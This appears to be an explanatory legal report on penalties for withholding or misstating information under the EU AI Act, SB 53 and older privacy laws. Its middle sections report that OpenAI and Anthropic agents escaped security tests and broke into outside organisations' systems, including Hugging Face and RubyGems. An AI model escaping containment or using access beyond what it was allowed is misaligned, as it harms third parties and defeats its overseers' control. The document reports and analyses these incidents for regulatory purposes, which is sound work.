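| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |
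| Contempt of court in the United States | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, and possibly prosecution |

The 2026 amendments added Article 75c to the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office's powers over the systems the article covers, such as Tern's chatbot, took effect on 2 August 2026.

Suppose Tern has a turnover of €20 billion. The limit under Article 101 is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

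The highest daily penalty, under Article 75c or the Digital Services Act, is

0.05 × (€20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €2.7 million.

For any company with a turnover below €500 million, three per cent of turnover is less than €15 million, so the fixed sum of €15 million is the limit under Article 101. A start-up with sales of €10 million could in theory be fined one and a half times its annual turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and is very unlikely to go that far. National authorities could fine the same start-up at most €100,000 for a false answer. Under the rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, small companies get the lower of the two figures in Article 99, a concession that Article 101 does not include.

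Under Article 75c, refusing to answer can cost a company three times as much as lying. If Tern ignores a binding order about its chatbot, it can be fined up to €600 million, plus daily penalties. If it sends false figures, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* puts the limit at €200 million. A company comparing the two limits might wrongly conclude that lying is cheaper. The AI Office could argue that a false reply also fails to comply with the order, which would make the higher limit apply.

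Refusing an optional request carries no penalty. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* covers chatbots and other finished systems. When the AI Office sends a simple request under this article, it must tell the company that a reply is not required. A company that thought the "simple request" it received in August under Article 91 was optional can therefore cite Article 75a for that meaning.

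American penalties for breaking AI laws are tiny by comparison. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If it skipped all four quarterly summaries to California's emergency office, it might owe $4 million. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

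Fines for contempt of court can be much larger than the usual penalties for withholding information. In 2023 Twitter missed the deadline to comply with a search warrant for data from Donald Trump's account, and a federal judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day that doubled each day after that. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. If it had been two weeks late, the total would have passed $800 million. A court can use the same power to enforce a demand from the FTC. By contrast, the statutory penalty for ignoring a section 6(b) order is roughly $700 a day and starts only 30 days after a notice of default. An employee who knowingly lies to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years.

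### Whether the Commission can fine a model provider by the day

Article 101 authorises the European Commission only to fine providers of general-purpose models. Neither it nor the implementing regulation on procedure empowers the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments on them. Both mention such payments, Article 101 (in the Commission's online text) when it explains what to consider in fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation in its rules on time limits.

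When EU legislators wanted daily penalties, they wrote a clear power to impose them. Article 75c lists seven purposes for which the AI Office can impose daily penalties, including making a company answer a binding request, and sets the limit of 5 per cent. The stray words in Article 101 look like a leftover from drafting. EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and the Commission cannot create one in a procedural regulation. Tern would therefore probably win a legal challenge if the Commission imposed daily penalties on it for withholding Tern 2's technical documentation.

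The gap matters more for the incentive to answer than for the amount a company pays. At the maximum rate, daily penalties take 219 days to reach 3 per cent of turnover, whatever the company's size. But a company can stop a daily penalty by answering, whereas once the Commission has fined Tern for its silence, Tern has no new financial reason to answer. The Commission could send another request and fine Tern again for ignoring it, but it would have to repeat the whole procedure. It would do better to wait longer before deciding on the first fine, because it can increase the fine for a long infringement.

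The AI Office could also use its powers under Article 75a to make a binding request about the chatbot instead of the model. This would work for questions about the chatbot's compliance, but probably not for the number of operations Tern used in training, which concerns only the model.

### From suspicion to fine

Suppose Tern sent its false answer on 1 October 2026 and the AI Office began to doubt it the following March. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can send further requests and test the model before opening proceedings.

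In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures at this early stage, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act covers. Hiding a test for biological weapons might meet both conditions, but omitting a figure for energy use would not. Tern could object that the Act never mentions interim measures against models and requires the Commission to write procedures only for evaluations and fines. That argument is reasonable, and the Commission would be in an awkward position if it first had to answer it during an emergency.

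The Commission then opens proceedings and, if it still thinks Tern misled it, sends its preliminary findings. Tern can't ask to see the evidence until then. It has at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the March 2026 draft that PPC Land (2026) described. The response can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words, not counting supporting evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The response must be correct and complete, so a misleading defence could make things worse for Tern.

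Three weeks is a short time for engineers to reconstruct an old test. Tern's outside lawyers and experts, who can read the unredacted file, have one week after getting access to request versions that Tern's own staff may see. Tern can ask for more time if it gives reasons, but it would be sensible to start collecting its evidence when the first follow-up request arrives.

The Commission closes the case if Tern's response convinces it. Otherwise it sets a fine based on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and considers any commitments Tern made under the Code of Practice or in talks with the AI Office.

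Under the five-year limit, Tern could be fined until October 2031. A new request in September 2030 would extend the period to September 2035, and the final limit would be October 2036, plus any time the case spends in court. If an infringement continues, the five years begin only when it ends. A refusal presumably continues for as long as the company stays silent. It is less clear whether a false answer ends on the day the company sends it or continues until someone corrects it. The Commission has an obvious interest in the second reading, which would give it more time to impose a fine.

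Tern can challenge the fine in the EU courts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* explains that judges can review every decision the Commission makes under the AI Act, but have wider powers over penalties. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company with a weak case takes some risk by appealing. Once the fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

### Restricting or recalling a model

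For a large developer, losing access to the European market could be worse than a fine. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. It can also request that the provider write missing documentation, or reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider that ignores any of these requests faces the same 3 per cent fine.

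The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and end the matter. This suits both sides if the offer is good, but the AI Office can only judge the offer if the provider has told it the truth about the risk.

If Tern makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, withdrawing its model there would cost it about €11 million in revenue a day, four times the highest daily penalty. After 55 days the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. A recall would achieve much less against a developer that had published its model's weights, because people who had downloaded them would still have copies.

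Article 93 does not let the Commission withdraw a model just to punish a company for withholding information. But if Tern won't hand over its tests for biological weapons, and the Commission has no other evidence that the safeguards work, officials could reasonably conclude that they have to restrict the model until they know more.

### When withholding pays

Imagine that Tern's managers cared only about money. Hiding the forty-first test would pay if

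V > p × S + L

where V is the value of keeping the result secret, p is the chance that the regulator finds out, S is the sanction, and L is the other losses Tern expects from hiding it, such as lawsuits, departing customers or a restricted model.

Suppose revealing the test would delay a launch by two months and cost Tern €150 million, so V is €150 million. The table gives p × S for three chances of detection.

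| Chance of detection | Article 101, maximum fine | Article 101, a tenth of the maximum | SB 53, one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €60 million | €6 million | $100,000 |
| 25% | €150 million | €15 million | $250,000 |
| 70% | €420 million | €42 million | $700,000 |

If L were zero, Tern would gain by hiding the test in every case except two. It would break even at a 25 per cent chance of the maximum fine and lose heavily at 70 per cent. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, even certain detection would not deter Tern. Under SB 53 the penalty would barely affect the decision, and only the other losses could change it.

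A regulator can't raise the maximum fine, but it can investigate more thoroughly, for instance by checking more of a company's computer logs. In the table, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 70 per cent has the same effect as multiplying the fine by seven. Hiring a few more evaluators at the AI Office might therefore deter more companies than raising the percentage in Article 101.

The regulator notices an open refusal immediately, so the probability of detection, p, is 1. A company gains by refusing only if secrecy is worth more to it than the whole sanction and its other losses combined. A company that reasoned this way would omit information from its answers rather than refuse outright. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for both, so within that limit the Commission ought to impose much larger fines for false answers than for open refusals.

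Nobody outside the company can do this calculation properly. Tern may have a rough idea of V, but the regulator doesn't. Nobody knows the chance of detection, because nobody can count the omissions that regulators missed. There are no past fines under Article 101 to estimate S from. L might be the largest term, and it depends on things like whether newspapers report the story in the same week as an accident.

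Some rules are meant to make withholding unprofitable. National authorities, and the AI Office when it acts under Article 75c, must consider any financial benefit a company gained or loss it avoided. If they learned that the delay would have cost Tern €150 million, they could aim for a fine above that. According to the Council of the European Union's text of the amendments, the AI Office can also recover the full cost of investigating a breach by a finished system and must publish its decisions with the companies' names. Article 101 doesn't mention the benefit to the company, but the Commission could probably treat it as part of the gravity of the infringement.

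### Fines and complaints so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public. New York's law was not yet in force. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the Commission had held its powers for only four months. A company that received a request in late August would have had time to answer, but the Commission would barely have had time to check the answer, send preliminary findings and consider a reply. Privacy and vehicle safety regulators have already used older laws to fine companies for withholding information.

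The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

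The office has not announced a case on that complaint since. The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI itself, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. He can decline to pursue a complaint without explaining why.

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attacks on other organisations' computers, as his office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In the suit, he also accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas. But the title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

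The older law may well be the stronger one. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. On that basis, a California appeals court in 2022 upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The attorney general has also asked for an injunction. If he gets one and OpenAI disobeys it, a judge could hold the company in contempt, and the $1 million limit would not apply.

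## The first EU requests and the dispute over laboratory testing

The attacks that led California to sue OpenAI also gave the European Commission its first difficult case under the AI Act. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their AI agents got into other organisations' computers, and both have replied. But the companies were testing the agents at the time, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission has any power to investigate.

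### The letters of 24 August

The AI Office gained the power to compel answers on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's procedural rules came into force eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. That date comes from Mätzler and fits an interview that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

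More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The testing exemption doesn't help these companies, because the duty to publish a summary applies to models on the market, and officials can check a company's website to see whether it has done so. Some may have a simpler defence, since a model that went on sale before August 2025 doesn't need a summary until August 2027.

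The Commission also sent questions about safety and security to some developers of what Virkkunen called the "most advanced" models. She did not name the developers, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. She asked how the companies secured their models and buildings to prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model. She also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

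Euractiv also reported that if a company did not reply, the Commission could send a new request, and the company would risk a fine if it ignored that one too. The Act does not require a second request, because it lets the Commission fine a company for ignoring the first. This approach may explain the title "Simple request for information", if officials had the two steps of competition law in mind.

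### From October to December

The incidents happened before the letters. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems during security tests.

On 9 October Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Virkkunen had named both companies in an interview with European news agencies. She added that several Chinese companies had also received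 binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she named no companies but described the subjects of the requests as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on the day of the Dublin speech, explains why the two companies received requests, which Virkkunen has not done in public remarks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the article, says that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, and that the office sent its requests after finding those documents insufficient.

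Reports differ on when the Commission sent the requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts them in October. But on 9 October Virkkunen described letters the Commission had already sent, and their subjects match the ones she gave Euractiv in August. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have received theirs on 24 August, and the Commission may have waited until October to name them. The date affects the deadline for challenging a binding letter in court. A company that received one on 24 August had until early November, while one that received it in the second week of October would have until just before Christmas.

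The Federal Trade Commission also sent both companies civil investigative demands on October 14, seeking documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. No research exemption limits the agency's inquiry, but it must connect the incidents to consumer harm or deception.

In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary of an article in Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the new questions concerned how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

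The incidents are harder to count than they seem. Anthropic's count rose from three to four in August, when staff found records that the company's first search had missed. The question about where the EU was affected may have a legal purpose, because the Commission's argument for applying the Act depends partly on the answer.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc notes that the report relied on people familiar with the matter. On the record, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. These accounts can both be true, since officials can prepare a case before they open it. But headlines that the EU was "investigating" the two companies went beyond what the Commission had confirmed.

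### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

A company can also keep an incident from the AI Office by deciding that it was not serious enough to report. OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face hack. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By then, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

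The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. If OpenAI is right, it had no serious incident to report. It may have had none even if the researchers are right, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires certain kinds of harm, and an unsuccessful attempt may not have caused any.

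Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a forum. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the incident. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv is probably the better source, because its reporter asked the Commission directly which incidents OpenAI had reported, while Hennis was writing for a company that sells compliance training.

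*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a 2026 article by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, so his doubts about the reporting duty carry some weight.

The Code of Practice gives the AI Office another way to find out. Hennis points out that the Code uses a wider category than the Act, "near misses". Signatories must consider these when they identify risks and when they decide whether to revise their safety framework or a model report. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the office could ask for its records of near misses since January. The answer ought to include the RubyGems incident, whether or not it was serious. If the office asked only for serious incidents, OpenAI could apply its own interpretation of "serious".

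### The exemption for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption is sensible because a university that trains a model and abandons it a month later shouldn't have to document it for EU regulators. Regulators also want developers to test how well their models can hack, and a company might run fewer of these tests if each one brought it under the Act.

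Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that lawmakers had never imagined agents escaping from tests. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and then affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

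The comparison is a good argument for having a law on escaped models, but it does little to show whether the AI Act is that law. Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a business. OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face by failing to contain it. The phrase "putting into service" does not fit well either, because the Act uses it for an AI system that someone starts using for its intended purpose. Scannell said that applying the phrase to an escaped agent was "a bit of a stretch".

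The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might try to rely on that exclusion. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. That definition fits a hospital trying out diagnostic software much better than an accident.

The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that may stem from the model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, support a wide reading. Under recital 114, providers should take measures throughout a model's life, and under recital 115, they should report a serious incident that "the development or use" of a model causes. A company's duty to notify the Commission about a model can also arise before training ends.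 According to the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run. In the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has also signed, companies accept that they should manage systemic risk both before and after release.

Recitals help judges interpret an article but can't override it. The Code is voluntary and the guidelines are the Commission's own opinion, so neither can extend the Act. A court would have to reconcile the exemption in Article 2(8) with Article 55, and would probably try to give each some effect. The word "development" in Article 55 would have very little effect if the exemption covered everything before a launch. But the exemption would mean almost nothing for the largest models if Article 55 applied to every experiment from the first day of training.

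The most sensible reading is that once a company puts a model on the market, it becomes answerable for how it managed that model's development. While the model is on the market, the company must also control the risks of testing it further. A model that never goes on the market would mostly remain exempt.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this reading. The breach would then be the company's poor assessment, and the hack would be evidence of it, so the Commission wouldn't have to argue that an escape puts a model on the market. But this theory is strongest if the company was already selling the model in the EU or later began to. Euronews reported that the incidents took place before the models went on the EU market, so the Commission needs to establish which versions were involved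 and when each went on sale.

Either company could also contest a fine for the incidents it disclosed in July, because the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the company could argue that it can't be fined for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission might reply that the fines had been in the published law since 2024, or it could rely on failures that continued into August. The company's argument wouldn't apply to a false answer to a letter of 24 August, so the Commission may find it easier to punish a company for misdescribing a hack than for the hack itself.

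### Models that stay inside the company

The exemption covers research and testing, but companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. The Act deals with this mainly in recital 97. Under that recital, the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Developers can cite the first part and the Commission can cite the second, but neither is binding.

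The Commission's guidelines go a little further, treating a model as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Suppose Tern has trained but not released Tern 3, a model with systemic risk. The table shows how the duties might apply.

| What happens with Tern 3 | Do the duties for models apply? |
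|---|---|
| Tern is still training it and plans to sell it in the EU | The duty to notify the Commission does. Most of the others start when the model goes on sale. |
| Staff test it on isolated computers | Probably not yet |
| It escapes from a test and damages a Belgian hospital's records | Disputed. The anonymous official's argument would cover it, but the wording of Article 2(8) is against this. |
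| Researchers use it only to help design Tern 4 | Unclear. Tern would call this research, and the Commission would cite the end of recital 97. |
| Engineers depend on it to keep the public chatbot running | Probably, because it is essential to a service |
| It ranks applicants for jobs at Tern's Dublin office | Yes, if a court follows the guidelines, because it affects people's rights |
| Tern releases it in the EU and goes on testing it | Yes |

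The Act's application is least certain when a developer uses its best model to build the next one, because the developer can reasonably argue that the Act does not yet apply. This is also one of the most important cases, since the developer may gain abilities that no outsider knows about. California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because the summaries that large developers send the state cover internal use, at least for models above the law's threshold.

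### Asking about tests before release

Even if the Article 2(8) exemption covers the testing itself, it should not stop the AI Office from asking about the tests later. Most of what the office needs to know to assess a model on sale concerns events before the sale. For example, the Act requires companies to write the Annex XI file, which describes how they trained and tested the model. If the exemption barred questions about all earlier events, the office couldn't ask for that file.

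So if Tern had released Tern 3 in November, the office could ask in December about a test in July, including whether the model had tried to leave the test environment, who had noticed, and whether Tern had mentioned this in its model report. An escape in July is strong evidence of the risks Tern had to assess properly by November, even if Tern could argue that it owed no duties in July.

The office has more difficulty justifying questions about a model that Tern never releases, because it has to show a connection with something the Act does cover. Shared equipment would often provide one. If Tern 3 escaped from a test environment that Tern also uses for Tern 2, which is on sale, the office needs to know how it escaped to judge whether Tern can test Tern 2 safely. A safety framework that covers both models would also provide a connection. A question about Tern 3's training data would be harder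 to justify, since the answer would reveal nothing about Tern 2.

The office can probably also ask for facts that show whether the exemption applies, such as the version involved and its release date. A company can hardly withhold a model's release date by arguing that it had not released the model. The office therefore avoids much of the problem that arises when a regulator must prove that the law covers a company before it can demand the facts needed to prove it. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, so the office does not have to prove that they are providers.

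The wording of the letter would matter, as it did in HeidelbergCement. Stating its purpose as "to investigate this summer's incidents" would be risky, because the company could reply that the incidents fell outside the Act. Stating it as "to assess whether you evaluated and reduced the risk of losing control of Tern 2, as Article 55 requires" would give the office a firm basis for asking about a similar escape by another model. The November questions about changes to risk assessment and security are fairly safe too, because they concern how the companies handle the models they are selling now.

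A company that relies on the exemption would do best to say so. Tern could answer every question about Tern 2, list the questions about Tern 3 it was not answering, and explain why. The AI Office could then narrow its questions, explain the connection, or test the point in court. If Tern left out the same facts without saying so, the office could treat the reply as incomplete or misleading, and Tern's legal argument would sound like an excuse made up afterwards.

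### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Neither company is known to have refused a question from the AI Office. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed in December that both had replied to its requests, and the Commission has not publicly called either reply incomplete. The documents it reportedly judged insufficient had been submitted voluntarily before the requests. The extra questions in November might mean that the first replies left gaps, but some of them, such as the one about models becoming harder to monitor, seem to cover new subjects.

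OpenAI and Anthropic have said very little about the requests. Neither responded immediately when Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted them, or when Bloomberg asked in December about formal proceedings. Bot Mutiny notes that the Euronews article contained no response from either company. In that article, an outside lawyer argued that the Act doesn't cover testing, but this isn't evidence that either company has adopted the argument.

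OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, which would make the argument slightly awkward for it. OpenAI could answer that it was being cautious. As Hennis points out, the Code of Practice states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A company that reports an incident when the law is unclear does not accept that the law required it to. Anthropic could defend its voluntary documents in the same way. If the Commission held such cooperation against either company, other developers would have good reason to volunteer less.

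## Privacy and online safety regulators that got partial answers or none

The AI Office could not compel a developer to answer until August 2026, but privacy regulators have been sending binding questions to chatbot companies since the spring of 2023. They often got less than they asked for, and some of the cases have reached the courts. In one Australian case, nobody asked questions for twelve weeks because the government did not know about the incident.

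### Four older powers

Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national privacy regulator order a company to provide any information the regulator needs for its work, and to give access to personal data. Article 31 obliges the company to cooperate. The regulator doesn't have to count training operations or show that a product is an AI model, because the GDPR covers the processing of personal data, and a company that trained a chatbot on web pages has almost certainly processed some, such as people's names.

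In Britain, the privacy regulator and Ofcom, which covers online safety, can send binding information notices. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for the answer and can be prosecuted if the company doesn't give one. Itai Tech ran a website that used AI to make clothed people look naked. In November 2025, Ofcom fined it £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for ignoring an information notice.

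Australia's eSafety Commissioner can use a transparency notice to ask a company how it meets the government's safety expectations for online services. The company can be punished for not answering properly, but not for falling short of the expectations. The Commissioner then publishes a summary of the answers, so the public learns much more from this power than from the others.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot only if it is, or belongs to, a very large platform or search engine. The European Commission can request information from the company that runs one through either a simple request or a binding decision. In March 2024 it asked Microsoft about the risks of the AI features in its search engine, Bing. Two months later it sent a binding request for internal documents and data that Microsoft had left out of its first reply, and gave the company ten days to respond.

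### DeepSeek's early reply to Italy

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and millions of people downloaded its chatbot within days. On 28 January Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, sent questions to the two companies behind the chatbot and gave them 20 days to answer. It asked which personal data they collected, where the data came from, why they used it and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. According to Garante Privacy's press release *IA* (2025), the regulator also asked what information DeepSeek used for training and, if it had scraped personal data from the web, how it told the people concerned.

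The companies replied within one or two days. The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), dates the reply to 29 January, while the regulator's press release dates it to 30 January. The companies said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

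The Garante found that the app had disappeared from the stores, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still log in. On 30 January, with more than two weeks of the deadline left, the regulator ruled that DeepSeek did offer its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied. It found that the companies had breached Article 31 by failing to explain the main facts about how they used personal data, and it ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". Agostino Ghiglia, a member of the regulator's board, said that DeepSeek's response had "worsened its position", according to Madhyamam, an Indian news site.

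DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy, although people there could still open its chatbot in a browser. It might have had a respectable argument if it had blocked Italian users from its website before replying.

The public learned almost nothing from DeepSeek's reply. The Garante found the answer to one of its questions, whether the data went to China, in the company's published privacy policy. DeepSeek didn't explain in its reply what it had used for training. The order also didn't fully keep the service out of Italy. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already installed the app could still use it and that the website remained available. Disobeying the order can be a crime under Italian law, but managers in Hangzhou who never visit Italy have little reason to fear prosecution.

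Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, had more success with DeepSeek. In June 2025 it opened a case over whether the company had warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. It asked for a full list of DeepSeek's services in Italy and the number of Italian users, according to ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre. This time DeepSeek negotiated. According to the legal blog GALA, it promised to add a banner in Italian for questions on sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and to translate its terms and conditions. It also agreed to report on its progress within 120 days, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). If it did not make the changes in that time, the authority could reopen the case and fine it up to €10 million.

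DeepSeek, which had denied entering the Italian market, agreed a year later to adapt its chatbot for Italians, probably in part because the competition authority offered to end the case without a fine, on conditions that were fairly easy to meet. Fang Liang, of the consultancy Concordia AI, told The Star that changes to the interface and terms were relatively easy, while technical improvements were harder to guarantee. DeepSeek would probably have found it harder to satisfy the Garante about its training data and its servers in China.

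### OpenAI's answers to Italy

Before DeepSeek, the Garante had blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023 and ChatGPT the following month. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The regulator learned of this from the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante sent its questions on 4 April. A week later it offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). The conditions included a proper privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the conditions due that month, and ChatGPT returned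 to Italy.

OpenAI gave full answers later, taking 45 days to reply to each of two sets of questions, in May and November 2023. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), the decision that eventually followed, summarises the replies in detail. OpenAI told the regulator that more than 99 per cent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The rest came from licensed collections or from OpenAI itself. The company also said it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works.

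OpenAI told the Garante much more about its data than most developers publish, but some of its answers lacked detail. The Garante asked whether OpenAI used tools that recognise names, places and dates in text, and how it handled what they found during training. OpenAI referred the regulator back to its general answer about safeguards. In November it also supplied an undated assessment, which the Garante had expressly requested, weighing its interest in using people's data against their rights.

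The missing date mattered because a company must choose a legal basis before it starts using personal data. OpenAI had trained the model before it opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The earliest draft of another assessment, on risks to privacy, dated from 24 February 2023. The Garante concluded that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis in time. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT began as a free research preview, that the GDPR did not apply until people in the EU began using ChatGPT as a service, and that work on the assessment had begun on 11 January 2023. This exchange shows why it is useful for a regulator to ask for a document in its original form, with its dated drafts, since a new written explanation would probably have described OpenAI's reasoning without showing when anyone had first thought of it.

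OpenAI had also reported the March bug to the wrong regulator, in the Garante's view. It notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, and included the number of people affected in each EU country. It did not notify Italy, where the bug had potentially affected 440 people. OpenAI said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the information on. But it did not formally set up its Irish subsidiary until 24 March, so the Garante held that Italy had been entitled to its own notification.

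In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for this and other breaches, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the whole decision.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), rests only on which regulator should have handled the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the privacy regulator of that country. Ireland formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges. The court accepted that the Italian case had begun lawfully but held that the Garante should then have transferred it to Ireland. The Garante replied that it had sent Ireland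 the breaches that were still continuing and kept only those that had ended. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It also thought it illogical for a regulator's authority to depend on how long a breach had lasted, because a judge would have to examine the merits of a case to decide which regulator should have handled it.

The judge therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement when a company launches a product. That worry seems justified, because a developer could launch across Europe without an office there, answer national regulators' questions for a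 year, and then open a subsidiary before any of them reached a decision. How serious the gap is depends largely on whether the new lead regulator continues the earlier investigations.

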